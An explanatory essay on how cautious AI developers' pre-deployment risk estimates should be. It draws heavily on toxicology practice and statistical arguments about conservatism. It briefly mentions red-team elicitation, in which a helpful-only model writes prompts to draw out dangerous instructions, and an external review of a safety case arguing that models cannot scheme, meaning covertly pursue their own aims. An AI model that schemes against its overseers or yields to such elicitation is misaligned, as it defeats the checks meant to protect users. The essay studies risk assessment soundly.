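# How conservative should pre-deployment AI risk estimates be, and who pays for the caution

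## What it means for a risk estimate to be conservative

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff estimate how often the model will fail in use and how much harm the failures could do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, presents a way of forecasting rare failures whose forecasts were too high more often than too low. The paper says low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they give developers a false sense of security, but it still calls the tendency to overestimate a bias and lists reducing it as future work.

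A conservative estimate is one chosen because it is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. The idea has a long history in toxicology. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, a committee member's appendix to a 1994 National Academies report on how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges air pollutants, defines conservatism in almost these words and stresses that the choice is deliberate. An estimate that is too high by accident is wrong, not conservative. The appendix also separates conservatism from the price that a society puts on a life. People could still disagree about how much to spend on reducing a risk if they knew its exact size, but conservatism applies only when the size is uncertain.

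### The estimate and the decision it feeds

Safety standards express the level of a risk as a combination of how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which estimates the size of the risk, from risk evaluation, which judges whether that risk is acceptable under criteria set beforehand. Environmental regulators make much the same distinction under older names. In the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), *risk assessment* means organising and weighing the scientific evidence about a threat, usually to arrive at a probability of harm. *Risk management* means deciding whether and how far to reduce the risk, taking non-scientific considerations into account as well. The separation is meant to stop decision-makers' preferences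 from improperly shaping the estimate.

AI developers have to estimate the rate of rare failures because their tests are too small to measure it directly. As Jones and colleagues note, a test set typically holds hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in public use handle billions a day. Suppose each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing dangerous instructions out of a model. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly find nothing, but over a million prompts the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If the true rate were ten times lower, that chance would be about 10%, and if it were ten times higher, a failure would be almost certain. A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures is compatible with all three rates, so developers have to extrapolate, and someone has to decide how to handle the remaining uncertainty.

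In aviation and nuclear power, such estimates often reach the decision maker through a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same for the most capable AI models. A safety case has a scope within which it holds, objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, and evidence for those arguments. The developer writes it, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator then decides whether to proceed. Everyone involved presumes the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds.

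Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents could produce safety cases that look coherent but that no decision maker really understands. They ask developers to show that every simplification in the argument is true enough for the decision being made. A failure rate that everyone knows is overstated could plausibly pass that test if the accurate figure would lead to the same decision. If the overstatement changes the decision, the developer would have to defend it as a deliberate choice.

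A decision can also depend less closely on the estimate than the scheme suggests. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows external release of a model only after the company has found the model's assessed capabilities acceptable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that its models were not capable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used that argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had produced it as research.

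### Putting a number on an uncertain risk

The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) defines *uncertainty* as a lack of precise knowledge about what the truth is. *Variability* is a real difference between people or situations, such as when one user's prompts break a model's safeguards a thousand times as often as another's. Not knowing how many users break the safeguards that often is uncertainty.

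Uncertainty about a number, which the National Research Council calls parameter uncertainty, needs different handling from uncertainty about a theory, which it calls model uncertainty. The Council gives an example of each. In the first, 3 of 30 mice develop tumours. The risk to mice is around 0.1, but with so few animals anything from 0 to 0.2 is plausible. In the second, 200 of 1,000 mice develop tumours, so the risk to mice is 0.2 with almost no sampling error, but scientists give even odds on whether the effect has any relevance to humans. The average is 0.1 and the limits are 0 and 0.2 in both cases, but in the second, neither theory allows a value of 0.1. The Council advises against averaging rival models to set standards.

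Anyone who must report a single figure can choose from several. A *central estimate* comes from the middle of the plausible range. It may be the mean (the probability-weighted average) or the median (the value that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below). An *upper bound* is a value that the assessor believes, with a stated confidence such as 95%, the true risk does not exceed. A *margin* is extra room that someone adds to an estimate or a threshold to cover what they do not know. For example, toxicologists divide a dose from a study by an uncertainty factor, often 10.

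*Calibration* is the agreement between forecast rates and observed rates. A conservative forecaster can be well calibrated if the truth exceeds her 95% upper bounds about one time in twenty. But her readers need to be told that the estimates are upper bounds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates as a score such as "moderate", a matrix of probability and impact, or a probability distribution, but specific guidance on how to show the uncertainty is lacking. A regulator who sees only "moderate" cannot tell whether the developer rated a median or an upper bound.

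### Four places where caution can enter

The choice of tests can make a risk estimate more conservative. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do or how it can fail, and more of it generally raises the measured failure rate. For their misuse forecasts, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude that they had trained only to be helpful to write prompts designed to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Failure rates on such prompts may help predict how the model responds to determined attackers, but they are a poor guide to its failure rate with ordinary customers. A developer who applies them to all traffic is being conservative, intentionally or not.

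Conservatism can also enter through the model or assumption used to infer real-world risk from test results. The sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and another for further training. In toxicology, the National Academies appendix recommends that the EPA choose, among the models that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible, the one that tends to give the higher risk. The National Research Council puts the spread between rival models of the same data at a factor of 1,000 or more.

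Once the tests and the model are fixed, the assessor still has a range of values and can report the median, the mean, or something near the top. Assessors can also build caution into the threshold or the decision rule. In the sample case from Buhl and colleagues, a system's risk is unacceptable if its probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. They also presume that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise, which makes the decision rule cautious without setting a number.

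For a single yes-or-no decision, it doesn't matter in which of these places the margin is applied. Suppose a developer's median estimate is 2 serious failures per million conversations, her limit is 10 per million, and she wants a tenfold margin.

| Where the caution sits | What the developer does | Estimate per million | Limit per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Compares the median with the limit | 2 | 10 |
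| Tests | Uses prompts that fail ten times as often as ordinary ones | 20 | 10 |
| Assumption | Supposes that cleverer prompting will make failures ten times as common | 20 | 10 |
| Reported number | Reports a high percentile, ten times the median | 20 | 10 |
| Threshold | Tightens the limit tenfold | 2 | 1 |

Without caution she releases the model. With it, wherever she puts it, the estimate is twice the limit and she holds the model back.

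The options are equivalent only in that respect. If her testers, her modellers, her report writers and her board each add the tenfold margin without telling the others, the estimate rises to 2,000 and the limit falls to 1, for a total caution factor of 10,000. Combining separately chosen conservative values by multiplication is called *stacking*. Some margins are also easier to see than others. Her board knows about a tightened limit because it set the limit, but the people who ran the tests may be the only ones who know that they chose hard prompts. The National Research Council holds that risk managers should choose the degree of conservatism, and warns that they may not know how much they are choosing if nobody has calculated the uncertainty. When estimates are reused to compare models, a figure of 20 per million that contains a hidden margin will look worse than a rival's plain median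 of 5, even if the rival's model fails more often.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

If conservative estimates lean high, an unbiased estimate should lean neither way. Statisticians define "unbiased" in two ways. An estimate is *mean-unbiased* if its errors average out to zero, so large misses count for more than small ones. It is *median-unbiased* if it is too low exactly as often as it is too high, whatever the size of the misses. The two definitions agree when the errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. Errors in estimates of small risks are rarely symmetrical, because a risk cannot fall below zero but can easily turn out to be ten or a hundred times what people thought.

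The National Academies appendix illustrates the effect with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In a state with some badly affected areas, a randomly chosen home is unlikely to exceed about 10 picocuries per litre, but the average over all homes may be 10 or more because a few have very high levels. The arithmetic is the same when the spread comes from ignorance rather than from variability between homes.

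The usual model for such a quantity is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If *s* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

mean = median × exp(*s*² / 2).

If an assessor's standard error is a factor of ten in either direction, *s* is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The mean is then about 14 times the median, and the 90th percentile is about 19 times the median. The true value has about a 12.5% chance of exceeding the mean, a probability that depends only on *s*. A forecaster who always reported the mean would therefore be right on average but too high seven times out of eight. Always reporting the median would give estimates that were too low half the time, and by enough to badly underestimate the total harm.

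The gap grows quickly as uncertainty increases. The table is based on calculations by the National Research Council, plus a row for the tenfold case derived from the same formula.

| *s* | Standard error as a factor | Mean ÷ median | 95th percentile ÷ median | Chance that the truth exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 31% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 27 | 16% |
| 2.3 | 10 | 14 | 44 | 12.5% |
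| 3 | 20 | 90 | 139 | 7% |
| 4 | 55 | 2,981 | 721 | 2% |

In the last row the mean is about four times the 95th percentile, so a developer who reported a 95% upper bound would be giving a figure far below the average risk. The National Research Council calls the percentile at which an estimate sits its *level* of conservatism, and how far it lies above the mean the *amount*. The 95% bound in this row has a high level of conservatism but a negative amount.

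Which sense of "unbiased" matters depends on how the estimate will be used. According to the National Academies appendix, a risk-neutral decision maker, who minds an overestimate as much as an equal underestimate, needs at least the mean. By that standard the median is "anti-conservative". The argument is sound but incomplete, because the mean depends mostly on the far upper tail, which assessors usually know least about. A lognormal tail also extends past 100%, which no probability can exceed, so the formula exaggerates the gap between the mean and the median for failure rates that are not tiny.

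An estimate whose errors average zero on a logarithmic scale is too low on average on the ordinary scale. People who express risks in powers of ten often miss this because they tend to assume that a 100-fold error upwards balances a 100-fold error downwards. In an example from the National Research Council, a risk of 1 in 100,000, uncertain by a factor of 100 either way, averages about 1 in 2,000. For a lognormal quantity, the estimate that balances errors on the logarithmic scale is the median, which is lower than the mean.

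Jones and colleagues use the median sense. Their forecasts of the worst prompt in a deployment were too low 34% of the time, and they call the method biased because an unbiased one "should underestimate 50% of the time". We can't tell from the 34% alone whether the forecasts are too high on average. If the errors were lognormal, a method that is too low 34% of the time would be exactly right on average when the standard error was a factor of about 2.3. With a tenfold standard error, its forecasts would be less than a fifth of the mean, and removing the "bias" would lower them further.

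## How toxicology builds caution into a safe dose

Toxicologists had to estimate rare harms from small tests long before AI developers did. A long-term animal study typically has about 50 animals at each dose. An EPA technical panel noted in 2002 that such a study can detect an effect only if it affects roughly one animal in ten. Regulators want limits that leave people with a risk closer to one in 100,000, so since the 1950s they have divided the dose from the study by a margin. In toxicology, a lower safe dose is a more cautious estimate because it implies a more dangerous chemical.

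### From an animal study to a reference dose

A *reference dose* is an estimate of how much of a chemical a person could take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) describes how to set one for harms other than cancer and genetic mutation. For these harms, the agency assumes the body can compensate for small doses, so damage begins only above some threshold.

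Assessors first find the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose, reasoning that a limit which prevents this effect will prevent the others too. If they cannot tell which test species most resembles humans, they use the most sensitive one. From the chosen study they take the *no-observed-adverse-effect level* (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the animals showed no statistically or biologically significant increase in harm over untreated animals. If even the lowest tested dose did harm, they use that dose instead, called the *lowest-observed-adverse-effect level* (LOAEL).

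They then divide by an uncertainty factor for each gap between the study and the people they want to protect.

| Gap | Usual factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Animals to humans | 10 | People may be more sensitive than the test species |
| Average to sensitive humans | 10 | Some people react to much lower doses than others |
| Short study to lifetime exposure | 10 | Harm may build up slowly |
| LOAEL to NOAEL | 10 | The study found no harmless dose |
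| Missing kinds of study | 3 or 10 | An untested effect might appear at a lower dose |

For the last gap, assessors often use a factor of 3 if they lack either a study of harm before birth or a two-generation reproduction study, and may use 10 if they lack both.

The EPA document works through an invented case, a 90-day rat study with 250 animals at each dose. At 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day), the rats gain 2% less weight than untreated rats, which the assessors judge harmless. At 25 mg/kg/day, they gain 20% less and develop enlarged, fatty livers, so the NOAEL is 5 mg/kg/day. The assessors apply a factor of 10 for each of three gaps (animals to humans, sensitive people and the short study), which gives a divisor of 1,000. They then multiply the divisor by 0.8 because the groups were unusually large, which lowers it to 800. The reference dose is 5 / 800, or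 about 0.006 mg/kg/day, which is roughly 0.4 mg a day for a 70 kg adult.

If 25 had been the lowest dose tested, a fourth factor of 10 would have applied and the reference dose would have been 25 / 8,000, or 0.003. The 2002 panel recommended limiting the combined factor to 3,000. It also recommended setting no reference dose when four or more gaps each call for the full factor of 10, because the data would be too thin to support one.

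The agency describes a reference dose as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten and does not treat it as a line between safe and unsafe. It dropped the older term "safety factor" because it suggested an absence of risk. If people in the example took in 0.01 mg/kg/day, more than the reference dose, the risk manager would examine the data closely and weigh the chemical's benefits before setting a legal limit.

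### Where the hundredfold factor came from

In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing animal doses by 100. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) calls the choice arbitrary, and the EPA document says much the same. Lehman and Fitzhugh assumed that 100 would cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the chance that the many chemicals in food would strengthen one another's effects. An international committee on food additives endorsed the number in 1957. The committee listed more things the factor should allow for, including the wider range of diseases in human populations and the difficulty of estimating how much of an additive people eat.

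Between the 1970s and the early 1980s, regulators came to describe the factor of 100 as two factors of 10, one for the step from animals to humans and one for differences among humans. This explanation no longer included mixtures of chemicals. In 1981, a United Nations panel on pesticide residues said it would not allow for mixtures separately because the possible combinations were unlimited and the data scarce. Martin and colleagues point out that the panel did not argue that the factor of 100 already covered them. The omission could matter because 100 chemicals that each independently harmed one person in 10,000 would together harm about 1% of people.

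In the early 1990s the toxicologist A. G. Renwick split each of the two factors of 10 that make up the safety factor of 100 into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react to it. He wanted assessors to be able to replace any part with a measurement for the chemical in question. By his own account, the limited data would have supported a full factor of 10 just for differences between species in absorption and clearance. But he chose values that still multiplied to 100, which toxicologists had used for almost forty years, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

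### Adequate rather than worst-case

Dividing a dose by 100 is not necessarily very cautious. According to Martin and colleagues, neither the factor of 100 nor its parts were ever intended as worst cases. Renwick called the two factors of ten that make it up an "adequate" scenario rather than a worst-case one.

Part of the division only converts an animal dose to a human one. Small animals process most chemicals faster than people do, so the equivalent human dose per kilogram is about four times lower than a rat's and about seven times lower than a mouse's. These figures are close to the median of the ratios that researchers have measured for individual chemicals. The factor of 10 therefore leaves a margin of only about 2.5 for a rat study, and 1.4 for a mouse study, to cover chemicals to which people are unusually sensitive. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using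 Human Cells* similarly concludes that only two of the EPA's five factors, those for sensitive people and for studies that did not identify a harmless dose, reduce the projected risk. It treats the other three as translating results from one setting to another.

Using another group's data on differences between species and between people, Martin and colleagues also estimated that the default factor of 100 is too small for 15–20% of chemicals when the limit comes from a rat study. The same data imply that the median chemical needs a factor of only about 15.

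These figures are rough. The comparison between animals and humans rests on 63 cancer drugs, most of them given to seriously ill patients at doses high enough to cause side effects, and the data on human differences come mainly from healthy adults. Other analyses put the share of chemicals needing a factor above 100 at under 5% to nearly 40%. Some groups clearly fall outside the usual allowance. The human factor allows 3.2 for differences in absorption and clearance. In a set of 44 drugs, 70% of premature babies in their first week took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear half the dose, but no child older than two months did.

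Nobody knows how much protection the limits give in practice. "Without appreciable risk" has no official numerical definition. Martin and colleagues infer from later guidance that regulators mean a risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million, but animal studies can't detect effects that rare, and human trials of toxic chemicals would be unethical. They conclude that the factors might over- or underestimate the differences they stand for, and that the available data can't be used to determine which. The EPA reported that some, but not all, of its scientists took the lack of widespread illness as evidence that the traditional factors were large enough. This evidence is weak because a harm that affected one person in 10,000 would be hard to notice among other causes of disease.

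Paustenbach (1995), an executive at an environmental consultancy, takes the opposite view of American practice in *Retrospective on U.S. Health Risk Assessment*. He wrote that regulators had standardised their methods by adding several layers of conservatism designed to overestimate the true risk. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because he was writing about whole assessments, which also include assumptions about how much of a chemical people take in and, for cancer, about how risk falls with dose. An assessment can use a factor of 100 that is only just adequate and still be very cautious in its other assumptions.

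### Why a weak study could earn a high limit

The NOAEL has a flaw that no uncertainty factor can fix. It is the highest dose at which a study found no harm, and a study can miss harm because it is too small. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), notes that studies with small groups or insensitive measurements tend to produce higher NOAELs.

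Two laboratories test a hypothetical chemical at the same doses, one using 10 animals per dose and the other 50. The same proportion of animals fall ill in both.

| Dose (mg/kg/day) | Ill, small study (of 10) | Ill, large study (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 30 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 6 | 30 |

When no untreated animals are ill, a difference is significant on a standard one-sided test at the 5% level if at least 4 of 10 treated animals are ill, or 5 of 50. In the small study only the top dose reaches that threshold, so on statistics alone the NOAEL is 30 mg/kg/day, a dose that made 30% of the animals ill. In the large study 10 mg/kg/day already reaches it, so the NOAEL is 3. Dividing by 100 gives a limit of 0.3 mg/kg/day from the small study and 0.03 from the large one, so using five times as many animals makes the limit ten times stricter.

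The small laboratory's result was the likely one. A dose that makes 30% of animals ill will escape detection about 65% of the time in groups of 10, but less than once in a thousand times in groups of 50. A manufacturer that pays for its own study can therefore save money by using small groups and expect a looser limit. In practice, assessors can treat three ill animals out of ten as biologically significant even if the difference is not statistically significant, and international guidelines on study design discourage very small groups. The multiplier of 0.8 in the EPA's example was meant to reward a large study, but it was a matter of judgement and its effect was much too small to offset a tenfold difference like this one.

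### Reading the dose off a curve

In 1984, Kenny Crump proposed the *benchmark dose* (BMD) as an alternative to looking for a dose without a detectable effect. The assessor chooses a small effect in advance, fits a curve to the results at all doses, and finds the dose at which the curve predicts that effect. The assessor then bases the limit on the lower confidence bound on that dose, the BMDL.

For effects that an animal either has or does not have, the usual choice is 10% *extra risk*, meaning that the dose harms a tenth of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy. If 20% of untreated animals develop a tumour, 10% extra risk means that 28% of dosed animals do. This level is close to what studies can measure. It also partly matches past practice, since reviews of older studies found that the extra risk at the NOAEL could typically have been as high as about 10%.

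In the invented example no untreated animals fell ill, so a simple curve is

risk = 1 − exp(−*b* × dose),

where *b* sets how steeply the risk rises. The best fit to the table is *b* = 0.0097, and it is the same for both studies because the proportions are the same. Setting the risk to 10% gives BMD = 0.1054 / *b*, or 10.9 mg/kg/day. To find the BMDL, the assessor looks for the steepest curve that is still compatible with the data at the 95% level. With 10 animals per dose, *b* could be as high as 0.0159, which puts the BMDL at 6.6. With 50 animals per dose, *b* could be no higher than 0.0122, and the BMDL rises to 8.6.

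| | 10 animals per dose | 50 animals per dose |
|---|---|---|
| NOAEL | 30 | 3 |
| NOAEL ÷ 100 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| BMD | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| BMDL | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| BMDL ÷ 100 | 0.066 | 0.086 |

The incentive now correctly favors larger studies, since the larger study gives a limit 30% higher. That gain is modest for five times as many animals, and the BMDL could not rise above the BMD of 10.9 however many animals the laboratory used. With a more flexible curve, the small study's BMDL would usually be lower and the gain from extra data larger.

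Regulators were slow to adopt the method. According to the National Academies' 1994 chapter *Aggregation*, proposals such as Crump's had not yet spread widely, and the usual procedures remained "rather crude". In 1995, the EPA published Crump, Allen and Faustman's *The Use of the Benchmark Dose Approach in Health Risk Assessment*. EFSA has preferred the BMDL to the NOAEL since 2009.

### Many curves instead of one

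The exponential curve in the example was an arbitrary choice, and other curves would fit the same points. Under EFSA's guidance, the assessor therefore fits eight curves to yes-or-no effects and sixteen to measurements such as organ weight, then averages the results, giving more weight to the curves that fit better. EFSA already preferred averaging in its 2017 guidance. The main change More and colleagues made in 2022 was to move to Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantities and updates it with the data.

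The change affects what the BMDL means. Under the older approach, "95%" describes how often the method would give a correct bound if researchers repeated the experiment many times. Under the Bayesian approach, it is the probability that the true BMD lies above the BMDL, given the data and the starting assumptions. If those assumptions are vague, the two methods give nearly the same BMDL. If the assessor has good information from earlier experiments, such as how often untreated rats of the same strain develop a disease, the Bayesian method can use it to narrow the range of plausible BMDs.

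Earlier evidence can raise a limit, just as extra animals can. It also gives an assessor who wants a particular answer something new to adjust. To guard against this, More and colleagues ask assessors to decide whether to use such information before they run the analysis, and to check how much the result depends on it. They do not ask assessors to recalculate old limits across the board, least of all where people's exposure is less than a tenth of the limit and a new figure would probably change nothing.

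American practice is similar. The EPA's 2002 panel described a procedure in which assessors calculate a BMDL for each relevant effect, or use the NOAEL where they cannot fit a curve. They then apply the uncertainty factors to each result and compare the resulting values before choosing a final one. The agency's software already offers Bayesian averaging for yes-or-no effects. The uncertainty factors have changed less than the starting dose. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment* (2023) still gives default factors of 10 for differences between species and 10 for differences among people. EFSA applies the same factors to a BMDL as to a NOAEL.

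### What the benchmark dose leaves open

Someone still has to choose the size of the effect, and that choice matters more than most improvements in the data. If the assessor in the example had picked 5% extra risk instead of 10%, the large study's BMDL would have fallen from 8.6 to 4.2, well below the small study's BMDL at 10%. Measurements such as body weight have no natural equivalent of 10% extra risk, so experts have to decide how large a change counts as harmful. More and colleagues say that regulators should not base a limit on an effect if nobody can justify a figure for it. Members of the EPA panel disagreed about whether a dose at which more than 10% of animals respond needs an additional factor, and the panel did not resolve the question.

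Averaging over curves works well near the observed doses, where the curves roughly agree, but it helps little far below them. A lognormal curve through the invented data passes close to the same points as the exponential one. At the large study's limit of 0.086 mg/kg/day, however, the exponential curve predicts that about 1 animal in 1,200 will fall ill, while the lognormal curve predicts about 1 in 230,000. The data from either study could not distinguish the two curves. This is the main reason why we still don't know how much protection a limit provides after a careful benchmark analysis, and why the result still needs uncertainty factors. Some toxicologists would replace these factors with probability distributions.

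With poor data, the BMDL can be far below the true BMD. It is still a valid bound, but it then reflects the weakness of the study more than the toxicity of the chemical. EFSA's guidance therefore includes a check before any curve-fitting. A study should be informative enough if at least three groups of responses differ significantly from one another. In the invented example, the large study passes easily and the small one fails. A regulator with only the small study can accept a very low limit, ask for a better study, or decline to set a limit. The NOAEL method would have given the same regulator a high limit, with no warning that the data were weak.

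### Fixed margins and margins that shrink

Toxicologists use two kinds of margin. One, the gap between the benchmark dose and its lower confidence limit, shrinks automatically as data accumulate. The other, the uncertainty factor, is a default that stays in place until someone makes a case for changing it. Assessors rarely accept such a case. By a 1996 count, the EPA had used a factor below 10 for differences among people in only 15 of 392 reference values. In a few of those, including the values for nitrate and fluoride, it used a factor of 1 because researchers had studied the most vulnerable infants and children directly.

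A default factor can still encourage testing if it is the right size. The EPA has described the extra factor for missing studies as partly an incentive for others to produce the data. A company that pays for the missing reproduction studies can remove a factor of up to 10, a far larger gain than the 30% from extra animals in the example, although the new studies may also reveal harm at a lower dose. Martin and colleagues argue that the standard factors do not currently work this way. If a default is set near the middle of the plausible range, measuring the true value is about as likely to tighten a company's limit as to loosen it, so the company is better off not measuring it. They would prefer defaults that represent a reasonable worst case, so that better evidence usually loosens the limit. Until that evidence arrives, however, limits would be too strict for most chemicals.

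The same choice arises in testing an AI model. A developer who reports only that 1,000 test prompts produced no failures is using something like a NOAEL, because a shorter test would have been even more likely to find none. If she instead reports a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, it is about 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 prompts without a failure and about 3 in 100,000 after 100,000, so further testing without failures lowers her estimate. But the bound holds only for prompts drawn from the same source as the test. If real users write very different prompts, the gap is like the one between rats and people, and another 100,000 test prompts of the same kind will not narrow it. To reduce that part of the margin, she would need different evidence, such as a comparison of failure rates in earlier tests and in actual use.

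## The case for erring on the high side

Regulators who rely on default values have to decide how cautious a default should be and how much evidence should displace it. Adam Finkel, a risk analyst, answered both questions in the 1994 National Academies appendix on "plausible conservatism", which he wrote on behalf of some members of a committee advising the EPA. Other members objected, and the committee did not recommend any principle.

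### Plausible conservatism

Finkel's rule applies when scientists have two or more fundamentally different theories for filling a gap in knowledge. Under the rule, the EPA should first find out which theories knowledgeable scientists consider plausible, then adopt as its default the one that tends to give the highest risk estimate. For cancer, the agency already assumed that risk at low doses is proportional to dose, so no dose is completely harmless. Finkel defended this linear model because it had substantial support in theory and data, no rival had much more support, and it gave higher risk estimates than the other plausible models.

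The default has to be plausible, which limits how high it can go. Some scientists had proposed curves on which risk falls more slowly than dose, so that a hundredth of the dose might still carry a tenth of the risk. Finkel thought such a curve might be right for a few chemicals but was not plausible as a general rule, so he would not have made it the default.

Finkel proposed that the agency abandon a default when there is "persuasive evidence, as reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists", that an alternative now marks the cautious end of the plausible range. Under this standard, which he acknowledged is asymmetric, a model that gives lower risks can replace the default only once scientists agree that the default is no longer plausible, while a model that gives higher risks needs only their agreement that it is plausible.

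The rule applies to the choice between theories. For uncertainty about the numbers within a theory, he wanted assessors to work out the whole distribution and let the risk manager choose how high a value to use from it.

### Early for the plane

Finkel's first argument is that the public would rather waste some money than lose some lives. An industry coalition had mocked the EPA's estimates by comparing them to an inflated forecast of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport. Finkel thought the comparison supported his argument, because a traveller would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late. If the ticket queue might take twenty minutes or no time at all, she will plan for twenty minutes.

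His opponents on the committee replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. Instead of a single number, they wrote, most travellers would want to know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, and that the chance of the drive taking over an hour is below 5%. Someone who knows this can still leave early, so they accepted the preference for caution and denied only that it has to be built into the estimate. Another weakness of the analogy is that the traveller bears the consequences of both errors herself, whereas when a regulator overstates a chemical's risk, the burden often falls on people other than those it protects.

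Finkel also cited US law. The Clean Air Act had long required standards with "an ample margin of safety", and a federal court had ruled in 1976 that the EPA could act before it was certain of harm. He considered the objection that expensive regulation makes people poorer and therefore less healthy, but he thought the data behind it were controversial and that the effect would at most partly offset the benefits of regulation.

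### "At least a reasonable doubt"

In 1978, the economist Talbot Page used a calculation to decide which error to prefer. As Whipple recounts in *Dealing With Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, Page argued that when the possible harm is many times the benefit, regulators should act on "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety rather than wait until harm is more likely than not.

Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, derives the threshold with an invented drug for nausea in pregnancy. Ten million women take it, and each gains relief worth $30 more than the drug costs, for a total benefit *B* of $300 million. If the drug causes birth defects, it will injure 1,000 children at a cost of $1 million each, for a total harm *C* of $1 billion. If *p* is the probability that it causes defects, keeping it on sale is worse than withdrawing it when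 *pC* > *B*, or

*p* > *B* / *C* = 0.3.

Withdrawing a harmless drug wastes $300 million. Leaving a harmful one on sale costs $700 million, after subtracting the value of the relief patients still get. The probability of harm that justifies withdrawal would be 50% only if the two errors cost the same.

Page then imagines 1,000 such drugs. Based on the evidence, the probability of harm is 10% for 300 of them, 40% for 500 and 80% for 200. He calculates the expected number of errors under his own rule, and the other figures in the table follow from his assumptions.

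| Policy | Harmless drugs withdrawn | Harmful drugs left on sale | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw if *p* is above 30% | 340 | 30 | $123 billion |
| Withdraw if *p* is above 50% | 40 | 230 | $173 billion |
| Withdraw if *p* is above 30%, but assessors report the 10% cases as 40% | 610 | 0 | $183 billion |

Under Page's rule, regulators accept more than ten false alarms for every missed danger, yet this still costs $50 billion less than waiting until harm is more likely than not. But the rule works only if *p* is the probability assessors actually believe. If they also inflate the weak cases, regulators withdraw every drug, and the result is worse than having no special caution. Page's argument therefore supports a low threshold for action rather than a high estimate, although he is often a natural ally for people who want conservative estimates.

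The rule also limits how much a clean test result should reassure anyone. *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Page, 1981) lists the low statistical power of tests as a typical feature of toxic risks. Suppose a regulator puts the chance of harm at 40%, and then a study with only a 35% chance of detecting the harm finds nothing. The chance of harm falls to just over 30%, so the drug from the example would still come off the market.

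Whipple argued that conservatism protects people only if missing a danger is far worse than a false alarm, regulators have enough money to address other risks, and removing the hazard doesn't create a new one. He doubted that these conditions hold in most cases. He also noted that regulators usually choose how much exposure to allow, rather than whether to ban something. Near the best limit, a small error in either direction matters little, because the changes in harm and in spending on controls largely cancel out. Whipple acknowledged that this might not apply to biotechnology or climate change, where an error could be large and hard to reverse.

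### Best estimates that are too low

An assessor's "best estimate" is usually the median or the single most likely value, so for a skewed risk such as radon it falls below the mean. In an article based on a 1989 law-journal paper, Finkel reports that only about one in five of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes had radon levels above the group's average.

Page found the same mistake in the courtroom. Suppose the threshold for action is a 1% probability of harm. Some experts put the probability at 0.1% and others put it at 10%, and a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the first group is right and a 30% chance that the second is. The probability is more likely than not below the threshold, but its mean is about 3%, so the judge should act.

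This argument justifies raising an estimate only as far as the mean. When the standard error is a factor of ten, a 95% upper bound is about three times the mean, and Finkel has to appeal to the public's preference for caution to justify the difference.

He also argued that assessors have to study the high end even if they only want the mean. If one theory implies a serious risk and another implies none, they can't calculate the average without working out how serious the risk would be under the first theory. For the same reason, he distrusted proposals to report a central estimate and let managers add a standard safety margin. Ten times the median is above the 95th percentile when the standard error is a factor of 2.7, but only about a fourteenth of it when the standard error is a factor of 20. His opponents could accept all of this and still object to showing regulators only the high estimate,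 since they wanted assessors to report it as part of a distribution.

Small samples are another reason for caution, especially at the low doses that people encounter. According to Finkel's appendix, sampling error alone can spread an estimate of a chemical's power to cause cancer over five orders of magnitude, even if everyone agrees on the model.

### Surprises

Assessors also leave out relevant factors. In the 1980s they commonly ignored the chemicals that people inhale from hot water in the shower, and assumed that people vary as little in their sensitivity to carcinogens as inbred laboratory rats do. Finkel thought it logical that undiscovered factors would more often add routes to harm than remove them, although he granted that some could show people to be more resistant than expected.

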